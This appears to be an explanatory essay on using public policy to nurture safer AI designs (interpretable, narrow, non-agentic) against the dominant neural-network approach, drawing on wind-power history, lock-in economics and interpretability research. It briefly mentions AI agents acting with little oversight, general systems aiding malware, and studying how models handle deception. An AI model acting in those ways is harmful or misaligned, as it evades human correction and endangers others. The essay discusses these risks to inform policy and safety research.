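# Can public policy foster safer kinds of AI against the dominant approach?

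## What does it mean to nurture a safer kind of AI?

Nurturing a safer kind of AI means using public policy to help systems with better safety properties compete with the kind most companies now build. A government can do this with ordinary policy tools, such as funding research, buying the systems itself, writing standards that favour them, or reserving certain uses for them. The policy would support a whole way of designing AI that most buyers in today's market would pass over. Much of the evidence on whether this could work comes from governments that tried something similar with other technologies.

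Wind power in Germany is a well-documented example. Wind turbines spread little in the 1980s because they performed poorly and cost too much. In 1990 the German parliament passed the Feed-In Law, which made electricity companies buy renewable power at 90% of the retail price. In 1994 the environment minister, Angela Merkel, still thought renewables were unlikely ever to supply more than 4% of the country's electricity. Their share rose from 3.6% in 1990 to 44.6% in 2022, according to *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions* (2026), a chapter on how large technical systems change. The law was one of several causes, but it made onshore wind worth building when the market alone did not.

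The equivalent for AI might be a health service that pays extra for diagnostic software whose reasoning doctors can follow, even though a cheaper general-purpose system could do more.

### The dominant approach

Developers build most advanced AI in much the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. Developers start with a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units, and feed it very large amounts of text, images or other data. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections. Over many adjustments, the network learns to detect patterns that no programmer wrote down. An image model, for instance, detects edges and simple shapes in its early layers and faces in deeper ones. Most leading models use a network design called the transformer, which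 picks out the most relevant parts of its input. Further training after this first stage, called post-training, accounts for a growing share of the improvement. Many newer systems are agents, which act in the world with limited human oversight, for example by operating a computer.

The dominant approach is to train large general-purpose neural networks on broad data and then, increasingly, to train them to act as agents. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

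Some of the safety problems come from the same features that make these systems useful. The network finds its own patterns, so even its developers understand its inner workings poorly. It is general, so a system that writes working software can also help write malware. And when an agent acts on its own, people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. The alternatives usually give up at least one of these features. Some are interpretable by design, so people can follow how the system reaches an output. Others are narrow and serve one task or domain. Still others are non-agentic, which means they predict or explain but are not trained to pursue goals in the world.

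The boundary between narrow and general-purpose AI varies by definition. The *International AI Safety Report* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. Under many other definitions, it would be a clear example of a narrow system.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

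In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "differential technological development" for the idea of steering technology towards safety instead of simply banning the dangerous kind. He argued that if a technology is feasible and promises large profits, somebody will probably build it despite a ban, since the world has many independent powers and nobody can watch them all. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for a self-replicating machine, where a single breach could be fatal. Bostrom thought people had more influence over how fast different technologies develop, and so over the order in which they arrive, than over whether they are developed. In biology, that would mean getting vaccines, sensors and protective gear before the weapons.

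The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, even if every important one arrives eventually. For example, Anders Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and that they would have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas had they come first.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) turned the principle into advice for research funders and regulators. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), has much the same substance. The 2022 paper distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. A defensive technology protects people from the risky one without changing it, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus. A substitute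 provides similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does. Applying the principle requires foreseeing which technologies will do harm and being able to change their relative timing. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible. They offered the principle as one way to generate policy options, which would then need a wider assessment.

Applied to AI, "differential technological development" can mean three rather different policies.

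One meaning is speeding up protective technology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for AI tools that favour defenders in computer security and help them patch vulnerabilities faster. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends that governments support special access to AI for cyber defenders by funding early research and, for instance, giving tax incentives to operators of critical infrastructure who adopt tools that find configuration errors. Neither proposal requires a different kind of AI, and the defenders' tools may well be products of the dominant approach.

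Another approach is to slow dangerous technology. Bostrom included delay in his definition but doubted that bans could hold. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds him too dismissive and compares bans to door locks, which are worth having even though they will not keep out a determined burglar. Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests that they tend to succeed when the technology needs large, visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when one body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when the incentives are strong and many parties have a say. Advanced AI needs very visible infrastructure but also offers very strong incentives, so these conditions do not settle whether a ban on it would work.

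*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a choice between spending computing power on safety research and spending it on making systems more capable. It describes this as a quantitative form of differential technological development. The model also includes the loss to customers, who go without services when safety research delays the finished system.

The remaining policy, fostering a safer kind of AI, means substituting a safer design for a riskier one. This is more demanding, and work on differential development has mostly focused on other policies for AI. Sandberg's main peaceful example of successful acceleration, for instance, is solar power, which is a substitute. For AI, however, he recommends faster progress on alignment, meaning methods for making powerful systems well-behaved. In his own scheme, alignment is a safety technology because it modifies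 the dominant approach without replacing it.

Nielsen's deeper worry about all of these policies is that well-informed people often cannot agree on which technologies reduce risk. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's seemingly defensive missile shield would make an American first strike more likely. In 2002, Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because he thought it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now. He advises re-evaluating such judgements regularly and getting them from independent and varied sources.

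This objection applies somewhat less to substitution, because comparing two designs for the same job is easier than predicting a technology's effects on the world. The comparison can still mislead, since a design might be safer in a hospital but no safer when someone uses it to cause harm. Sandberg also regards general-purpose technologies as especially hard to judge, because their effects are unpredictable and mixed.

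### Niches, regimes and outside pressure

Transitions research, which studies how one technical system replaces another, mostly in energy and transport, has the best-developed vocabulary for describing how substitution works. It starts from the premise that new technologies are usually worse than old ones. Early versions fit their eventual uses badly, so they cannot immediately compete on the market (Schot and Geels, 2011). Laboratories have plenty of promising designs, but these run into trouble in the "valley of death" between research and sale.

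A new technology that gets through that valley then faces a regime, meaning the established technology and the rules, skills, infrastructure and interests that have grown up around it. Schot, Kemp and colleagues (1999), in *Strategic Niche Management as a Tool for Transition*, a European project on cleaner transport, compared a regime to a grammar. Petrol cars come with filling stations, mechanics, tax rules and driving habits. An invention that fits all of these is far easier to adopt than one that needs new ones, so most technical change is incremental. For AI, the regime would include the data centres and specialised chips, the programming tools, the engineers' training and the tests developers use to compare their models.

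A niche is a space that shelters a new technology from normal market competition while it improves. Some niches exist already, such as a remote area that the usual infrastructure does not reach, or customers who will pay more for a cleaner product that performs worse. Others are created deliberately, such as the one the Feed-In Law made.

Niches rarely replace regimes on their own. Geels and Schot (2007) add a further level, the "landscape", which is everything outside the direct influence of people in the niche or the regime, including the wider economy, deep cultural patterns and large political developments. Most of it changes over decades, though wars, recessions and pandemics can change it suddenly. In their account, a transition happens when the niche technology improves and gains powerful supporters, the landscape puts pressure on the regime, and the regime becomes unstable, which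 creates a window of opportunity. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident put this kind of pressure on the regime in Germany. It turned many people against nuclear power, and some citizens, farmers and anti-nuclear activists put up wind turbines to show that there was an alternative.

Governments do not choose when an opportunity to change course will arise, so a safer alternative has to be working beforehand. A serious accident involving AI agents might turn policy away from the dominant approach, as Chernobyl helped turn Germany away from nuclear power, but a design that existed only in research papers would gain little from it.

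*The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions* divides a transition into four phases. First, outsiders experiment in small niches. Second, the technology gains a foothold in a market niche, where its design stabilizes and its makers earn a steadier income. Third, it spreads into mainstream markets, where its makers compete with established firms for customers and fight them over subsidies and regulation. Fourth, if it succeeds, it becomes the norm, with its own agencies, professional standards and habits of use. By this division, most AI designs proposed as safer are in the experimental phase.

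### Building a niche on purpose

In 1998, Kemp, Schot and Hoogma argued in *Regime shifts to sustainability through processes of niche formation* that policy could deliberately create niches. They observed that sustainable technologies that met users' requirements on performance and price were mostly not on the market, and that firms faced long development times and uncertain demand. They proposed strategic niche management, which they defined as the "creation, development, and controlled phase-out of protected spaces" in which people experiment with a promising technology in real use. The experiments are meant to show whether the technology is desirable, and to improve it and help it spread faster.

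It would be easy to read this as a polite name for subsidy, and both the learning aim and the planned end of protection tell against that reading. Someone who follows the definition does not assume that the chosen technology deserves to win. Schot and colleagues described the method as a strategy of probing and learning, as opposed to a device for pushing a technology onto the market. A public programme for a supposedly safer AI design would, on this view, have to be capable of finding out that the design is not safer, and of stopping. (How well the method works is another matter. Hoogma and colleagues, looking back in 2002, thought they had been over-optimistic about it.)

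Researchers who studied real niches found three processes in the successful ones. First, people's expectations of the technology converge and become specific enough to guide investment. Second, a varied network forms that includes users and regulators as well as engineers, and it becomes a constituency that will defend the technology politically. Third, the participants learn, in two ways that Schot and colleagues distinguish. In first-order learning, they make the technology work within existing arrangements, for example by raising the accuracy of an interpretable model until it matches a neural network on a standard test. In second-order learning, they question the arrangements themselves. A hospital might discover that its doctors catch more errors when they can see the model's reasoning, and conclude that accuracy on the standard test was the wrong thing to compare. Schot and colleagues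 expected experiments confined to first-order learning to contribute only marginally to a change of regime.

### Getting out of the niche

Protection that works too well can become permanent. In 2012 Adrian Smith and Rob Raven, two researchers in the same field, divided the work of a niche into shielding, nurturing and empowering. Shielding protects the technology from normal competition, and nurturing improves it through the learning, expectations and networks just described. While these two focus on the niche itself, empowering is political work directed outside it, in which advocates try to persuade investors, officials and the public that the technology belongs in the wider world. In Germany the guaranteed price provided shielding, and state research programmes for wind and solar provided some of the nurturing. An example of empowering came in 1997, when the government proposed cutting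 the price after lobbying by the utilities. Environmental groups, farmers, metalworkers and churches protested, and parliament rejected the cut.

Smith and Raven describe two kinds of argument for a technology. In fit-and-conform arguments, advocates promise that their technology will become competitive under the market's existing rules. In stretch-and-transform arguments, they say the rules are wrong and should change in the technology's favour. An interpretable model for assessing loans that is as accurate and as cheap as its rivals would be a fit-and-conform success. A law barring lenders from using models whose decisions they could not explain would be stretch-and-transform, and an interpretable model could then win even if it were somewhat less accurate.

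The second route is politically much harder because it requires more from people who are content with things as they are. The first has a less obvious drawback. Smith had earlier described the paradox that the innovations a regime adopts most easily are those that already resemble it, and these change it least. Suppose, for example, that the makers of a non-agentic AI system find that customers want it to book flights as well as compare them. The makers could sell more by adding the ability to act, but this would remove the property that justified public support.

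### What the evidence has to show

Whether this could work for AI depends on the answers to four questions, and a case from another industry is useful to the extent that it helps answer one.

An alternative AI design needs evidence that it is actually safer, whereas wind turbines were fairly clearly safer because they burn no fuel. The evidence should address the risk that people are worried about, since a system that explains its outputs clearly may still give dangerous ones.

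A safer kind of AI has to improve fast enough to gain on the dominant approach, which is itself advancing quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, leading systems at the start of 2026 could pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, which they could not reliably do three years before. Sandberg expects acceleration to work best on neglected or tractable technologies, particularly where a solid technical core already exists.

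A safer kind of AI also needs buyers. The buyer pays the full price, while much of the benefit goes to other people, so ordinary demand is likely to be too weak. There may still be some demand. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that uncertainty about safety is holding back adoption of AI, which suggests a market for assurance, although better testing of the dominant systems might satisfy customers just as well. Where private demand falls short, a government has to buy the safer systems itself or make rules that lead others to buy them.

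The final consideration is whether the protection can end. It ends well if the technology no longer needs it, or if the rules of the market have permanently changed. Ending it is also a respectable outcome if the technology turns out not to be worth having. Protection in European transport usually ended in none of these ways. Schot and colleagues reported that many demonstration projects had no successor once the funding stopped.

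## Why is the dominant approach to AI hard to displace?

A safer design would have to compete with an approach that most AI companies already use, and wide use can itself make a technology better. Each new user may bring more money for improvements, more people who know how to work with the technology and more compatible products. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. When the effect is strong, it can produce lock-in, where the established technology stays ahead because it is widely used, whatever its merits.

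### Arthur's model

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist Brian Arthur (1989), showed that lock-in can happen even when every buyer chooses sensibly. In the paper's model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two new technologies, A and B. Half the buyers (group R) naturally prefer A, and half (group S) prefer B. Each buyer takes whichever technology is worth more to them when they arrive, and keeps it.

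Suppose group R values technology A at 10 and B at 8, group S values A at 8 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value. Each buyer is equally likely to come from either group. At first, R buyers choose A and S buyers choose B, so the lead moves up and down at random. But once either technology is more than two buyers ahead, its extra adopters outweigh the other group's preference, and everyone picks it from then on. If the technologies start level, each has an even chance of winning, and the contest lasts only nine buyers on average (assuming indifferent buyers follow their group's preference). If A starts one buyer ahead, its chance of winning rises to two in three.

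Once A has won, a government that wants buyers to choose B has to cover the full difference in value to them. When A is 50 buyers ahead, the next S buyer values A 48 more than B and needs a subsidy above 48 to choose B. Subsidizing only the S buyers would stop the lead from growing but wouldn't shrink it, since R buyers would still choose A. To shrink the lead, the government has to subsidize R buyers too, and they need a larger subsidy.

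| A's lead | Subsidy an S buyer needs to choose B | Subsidy an R buyer needs to choose B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 1 | more than 5 |
| 10 | more than 8 | more than 12 |
| 50 | more than 48 | more than 52 |

If the government paid each buyer just enough to choose B, reducing the lead from 10 to 2 would cost about 52 units on average. Reducing it from 50 to 2 would cost about 1,272, or 24 times as much for a lead five times as large. In both cases, the spending would reopen the contest but not win it for B.

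In the model, the better technology can lose. Suppose all buyers are alike, technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each adopter, and technology B is worth 8 at first and gains 2. The first buyer picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, so every later buyer picks A too. After 100 buyers, A is worth 110, but B would have been worth 208 if they had all chosen it.

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the paper, Arthur (1983) concluded that timing is all-important for policy. A small subsidy will not revive a technology that has already lost, so a government with a clear favourite should support it at the outset. Arthur also suggested that governments could pay to explore promising but unpopular technologies, but warned that their eventual value is hard to judge. He gave solar energy as an example of a disputed case.

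The model simplifies real markets by assuming that buyers cannot wait for a technology to improve and that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. Arthur also described conditions under which two technologies can share a market. This can happen when the benefits of further adoption run out, or when growing use makes a technology more expensive, as when the best sites for hydroelectric dams fill up. It can also happen when customers have different needs. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted into the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton. These exceptions matter for AI because electricity may become scarce and a hospital may want something different from what an advertising company wants.

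### What keeps the dominant approach ahead

Running a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and chip makers now design their products around that operation. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) calls it a hardware lottery when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than other ideas. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects and with how the parts of an image fit together, are an example of a design that suited the hardware poorly. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips that researchers use for neural networks. A researcher using those chips would have had good practical reasons to give up on capsule networks, however promising they were.

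Designing a different chip is a large risk. Hooker estimated that a next-generation chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and the investment pays off only if people keep using the chip for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for models that already sell. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that in generative AI, chips tuned for transformers could hold back text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word.

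The more a safer design differs from the dominant approach, the more this hurts it. A non-agentic neural network could still use the same chips and much of the same software, but a system that reasons with explicit logical rules would gain far less from them.

Data and skills have accumulated in a similar way. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) describes a feedback loop around deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Once deep learning began to work well, it attracted investment, which paid for more data and computing infrastructure, and these made it work better still. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) argues more broadly that science gets stuck because researchers spend years learning one set of methods, reviewers with the same training are sceptical of unfamiliar ones, and funders ask for preliminary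 results that a new approach cannot yet supply. Mabrok supports this with historical cases from other sciences, so it is a plausible account of AI research but not a measurement of it.

Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their systems, also favour the established approach. Methods such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI evaluation, reports Koch and Peterson's argument that this happened partly because benchmarks reward little besides accuracy. More data and computing power can reliably make deep learning more accurate, while other methods may have strengths that the tests don't measure. Researchers who need a record score to publish in a prestigious venue do best to refine a proven method.

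Governments have changed these measures of success before. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts how DARPA, the US military's research agency, made shared tests the norm in AI research. This helped move the field from symbolic AI, in which people write the rules a program follows, to machine learning. The tests that now entrench the dominant approach therefore stem partly from a public decision about how to judge progress.

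### The scale of the spending

The largest source of increasing returns is probably money. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole year total $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026; EconoTimes, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*, 2026). These totals cover all capital spending, much of it on data centres and chips. The research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

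Public funding for alternatives has been much smaller. In 2018 DARPA committed $1.5 billion to research on new microelectronics, an amount the four American companies now spend in less than a day. Hooker welcomed the commitment as a sign of public interest but doubted that such sums would be enough.

Much of the future spending is already under contract. *数据中心四巨头未来数年将投入2.4万亿美元，豪赌AI基础设施* (the Chinese outlet IT之家, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of nearly $2.4 trillion in commitments by the same four companies for the coming years. About half of Meta's share is for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, some of which run for up to 30 years. The figures also include some commitments unrelated to data centres, such as consumer hardware and payments for content.

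Investors' expectations strengthen the effect. Arthur found that lock-in can become more likely when buyers try to predict what later buyers will choose, because a technology that people expect to win is safer to buy now. A company with a 30-year lease on a data centre also has a strong stake in the kind of AI that runs there.

Revenue supports the dominant approach less than the spending suggests. Amazon's cloud business grew by 37% in the second quarter of 2026 and still could not meet demand. Yet IT之家 also reported that Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, were spending more cash than their businesses brought in, and that Meta expected to do the same soon. If customers do not eventually pay enough to cover the investment, the regime could become unstable, as transitions researchers describe. But the buildings and chips would remain, and a fall in their price would mostly help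 designs that can run on them.

### Google DeepMind's argument about rival paradigms

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) is a safety plan by Google DeepMind researchers for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match skilled people at a wide range of tasks. It assumes that the dominant approach to AI will continue, and supports this assumption with six claims. The first three are that computing power, data and better algorithms drove past progress, that they can plausibly keep growing at the same rate until about 2030, and that this growth will probably keep producing more capable systems. The other three concern alternatives to the dominant approach.

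Claim 4 is that the current paradigm has a large first-mover advantage in expertise and capital. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year for 14 years, and the cost of training leading systems grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. Companies planned their computing infrastructure for the current paradigm, so a new paradigm could not use it as efficiently. Workers also specialised in the current one. In 2023, people signed up 6.8 million times for AI-related courses on the teaching platform Coursera.

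Shah and colleagues argue that researchers and companies will have less reason to invest in alternatives as long as the current paradigm keeps improving. Unproven paradigms are riskier and take longer to pay off, and switching could leave companies with expensive data centres they no longer need. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if the cost of leading systems keeps growing exponentially, a paradigm that achieves the same results more cheaply becomes more attractive, but they still expect the current paradigm to receive the vast majority of research investment.

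Claim 6 is that there is little evidence of any mature alternative with similar promise or a similar rate of progress. They call this argument "not decisive", because science has gone through many paradigm shifts and they cannot know about everything under development.

If funders neglect alternatives (Claim 5), few will mature, whether or not the ideas behind them are good. Claim 6 is therefore good evidence that no rival is about to overtake the dominant approach, but weaker evidence about what a well-funded rival could do. A government could also change the incentives described in Claim 5, since it can accept longer delays and more risk than a company.

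Shah and colleagues also define the current paradigm very broadly, as the use of growing computing power and data for learning and search. Their examples of real alternatives are systems that hardly learn at all and computer emulations of human brains. By this definition, many proposals for non-agentic or narrow AI fall within the current paradigm, so the claims are little evidence against them. The obstacles in Claim 4 would be most serious for designs that abandon large-scale learning.

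### Has AI research become narrower?

If lock-in has begun, more researchers should be working on fewer ideas. Klinger and colleagues looked for this in preprints, papers posted online before formal review. They used an algorithm to sort the papers into topics, then measured diversity in several ways, such as how evenly the papers were spread over topics and how different those topics were. On most of their measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning arrived, then stagnated from 2017 rather than collapsing.

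They also found that research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than other research and focused more on deep learning. Papers with company authors received about twice as many citations on average, and a large gap remained after they controlled for topic. Companies may therefore influence the field beyond their share of papers. But some universities, including MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, had some of the narrowest research profiles, although the estimates for single institutions were very uncertain.

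Newer measurements mostly suggest that AI research has narrowed further. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) finds that the field grew while its attention narrowed sharply after the transformer appeared in 2017, the same year that diversity levelled off in Klinger and colleagues' measurements. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that computer science papers have become more alike in topic as researchers gather around deep learning and generative AI, while mathematics and physics papers have not. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) also reports topic trends that fit the earlier finding.

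The field can still change direction quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year dealt with language models. In 2025, 3,720 did, almost a fifth of that year's papers. Several other major topics also stayed marginal for years and then surged within one to three years.

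This is evidence that AI researchers can leave a familiar topic, but weaker evidence that they can leave a paradigm. The topics that surged, such as language models and the diffusion models used to generate images, were all kinds of neural network and ran on the same sort of chips. An approach can also lose share of the field without losing researchers. The five conferences published eight times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017, so a minority approach could lose half its share and still have four times as many papers.

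### Deep learning was once the alternative

Deep learning, now the dominant approach to AI, is the best counterexample to lock-in in the field because it overcame the dominance of symbolic AI. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most mainstream researchers worked on symbolic AI, using LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules far better than neural networks. By Hooker's account, most of the algorithms behind deep learning existed by the end of the 1980s, and the earliest dated from 1963, but the field did not widely accept the approach as promising until decades later. Ordinary processors handled its calculations badly. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but these soon disappeared because no consumer market existed to fund improvements.

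Public money helped keep the approach alive while most of the field preferred other methods. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which receives much of its funding from governments, started a programme on neural networks under the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The programme brought together and supported a small, scattered group of researchers. In the terms of transitions research, this was a niche with some shielding and a lot of nurturing.

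The breakthrough also needed some luck. Manufacturers had developed graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games and animation, but they turned out to be very good at the parallel calculations that neural networks require. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

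Success on a public test then persuaded the sceptics. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet achieved a record low error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the start of the paradigm shift to this result. The researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that there had been "a lot of stigma around deep learning". He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without striking results on a test the whole field understood.

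Today's alternatives lack most of these advantages. Gamers paid for the development of GPUs, which in Arthur's model would be like a large subsidy to technology B, without any government funding. This gave neural networks an advantage because GPUs helped them much more than their rivals. A safer design that runs on GPUs can use them too, but each improvement in the chips now helps the dominant approach at least as much. A design that needs other hardware would require another large group of customers who want that hardware for other purposes.

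ImageNet also measured something that buyers already wanted. Deep learning won by being more accurate, so it was a fit-and-conform success under the field's existing rules. A safer design may be less accurate or less general than its rivals, and the benchmarks they use may not measure its main advantage. It would need a test of safety that sceptical researchers accept and customers care about.

A new approach to AI also faces much larger competitors than it would have in the early 2010s, when a few researchers with a handful of GPUs could outperform the best methods in their field. The dominant approach now has trillions of dollars in commitments behind it. A team that small could still show that a new design works on a modest problem, but not that it can match a leading general-purpose system.

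CIFAR's programme is still encouraging, because it suggests that keeping a minority approach alive can cost very little compared with making it dominant. But the approach it funded is easy to admire now, and governments have to choose without hindsight. Khanbayov and Kurban tried to identify topics about to surge from early patterns in publication. Only about a quarter of the topics they flagged surged, though this was twice as good as picking at random. A funder with similar foresight would do better to support several designs than just one.

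The time that deep learning had to develop may be the hardest thing to reproduce. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, which would leave a new niche only a few years. The history of neural networks gave Joshua Tenenbaum, an AI researcher whom Klinger and colleagues quote, hope that his own methods would one day succeed similarly, though he added that "it might take another couple decades".

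## Which AI designs are said to be safer, and what do they give up?

Among the AI designs proposed as safer, some interpretable language models already work, but the best-known non-agentic design is still mainly a proposal.

The four main candidates are models that are interpretable by design, narrow or "tool" AI, non-agentic predictors, and AI with mathematical guarantees. These can overlap, since a program that reads X-rays could be narrow, interpretable and non-agentic. They differ a good deal in what a buyer gives up, and so in how much government help they would need.

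### Models that are interpretable by design

The case for interpretable models began with high-stakes decisions about people. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to the common practice of training an opaque model and then using a second method to explain it. If the explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. Otherwise, the explanation is sometimes wrong, and users cannot easily tell when.

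Rudin also disputed the idea that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Some American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary program that can draw on more than 100 pieces of information, to help predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin compared it with a three-rule model, which predicts another arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. The three-rule model was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. A defendant can check whether the court applied the rules correctly and can object to the rules themselves, for example because they use age and sex.

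This works best when the data already consist of meaningful categories, such as age and number of offences. A language model instead turns text into long lists of unlabelled numbers, so developers who want it to be interpretable have to build the labels in.

One way to do this is a concept bottleneck. The network first scores a set of concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wings or the shape of its beak. It then works out its answer from those scores alone, so they are a complete account of what the answer depended on. No list of concepts covers everything that matters, so strict bottlenecks lose performance. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, describes hybrids that add an unlabelled channel for whatever the concepts miss.

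The company Guide Labs used a hybrid in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that no suitable library of concepts existed, so they had to make one. Their software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and used these to label over a trillion tokens, or pieces of words.

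The concepts enter just before the last step, in which the model scores each possible next token. Each score is the exact sum of the contributions from the concepts and the unlabelled channel. If the word "insulin" gets a score of 6, for example, the concept "diabetes" might contribute 4, "prescription drugs" 1.5, and the unlabelled channel 0.5. If diabetes is irrelevant to the question, a user can turn that concept down without retraining the model. Steerling-8B also traces its outputs to parts of the prompt and to similar passages in its training data.

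Madsen and colleagues tested how the concepts affect performance by training models with and without them, using amounts of computing power that varied about a thousandfold. The concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. They make up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the team estimates they would make up less than 1% of a leading model's. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, although those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the unlabelled channel.

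These results suggest that a safer design need not fall further behind as it grows, but Steerling-8B is far smaller than the leading systems. Its concepts are also built on top of an otherwise ordinary network, so a user can see that "diabetes" raised the score of a word, but not how the network identified diabetes as the subject of the passage.

OpenAI researchers have built models in which people can follow that part too. Each neuron in an ordinary transformer has very many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of these connections to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 in their sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping it accurate. The remaining part, called a circuit, was on average about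 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability.

One of these tasks was to close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another detects whether the mark was single or double, and a later component copies that information to the end of the text.

Understanding a circuit allowed the researchers to predict when a model would fail. One model judged how deeply nested a list was by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a plausible explanation after the fact, because the prediction could have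 been wrong.

A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the remaining connections in such models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Since a leading system already costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build, even the lower figure would raise the price to tens of billions. People also have to interpret the circuits, which took about a day of a researcher's time for each of the three that Gao and colleagues studied closely. They do not expect anyone to build a leading system this way, but they hope to use sparse models to study ordinary ones, for example by training a sparse model to mirror how an ordinary model handles deception. That would make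 the dominant approach safer without replacing it.

How much a design gives up to be interpretable therefore depends heavily on how much people need to understand. Designs seem to give up fairly little to show which concepts influenced an answer, but they give up an enormous amount to show how the whole network produced it.

Critics can object that neither kind of knowledge stops a model from giving dangerous answers, and that the unlabelled channel might carry the information people most want to see. Developers can at least measure how much of an answer comes through that channel, and a buyer could set a limit on it. Banks and hospitals would benefit from being able to find and correct a bad reason, even if this does nothing about the larger risks. Such organisations are the most likely early buyers because they have to justify their decisions to customers, patients and regulators.

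### Narrow and "tool" AI

Another way to make AI safer is to limit what it can do. The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A system with a high level of all three could replace people entirely and would, in Aguirre's view, be impossible to control.

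Tool AI lacks at least one of three properties: autonomy, generality and high capability. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, gives the example of AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players but could do nothing else. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and riskier. Aguirre says a tool can be dangerous without being inherently unsafe, like a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

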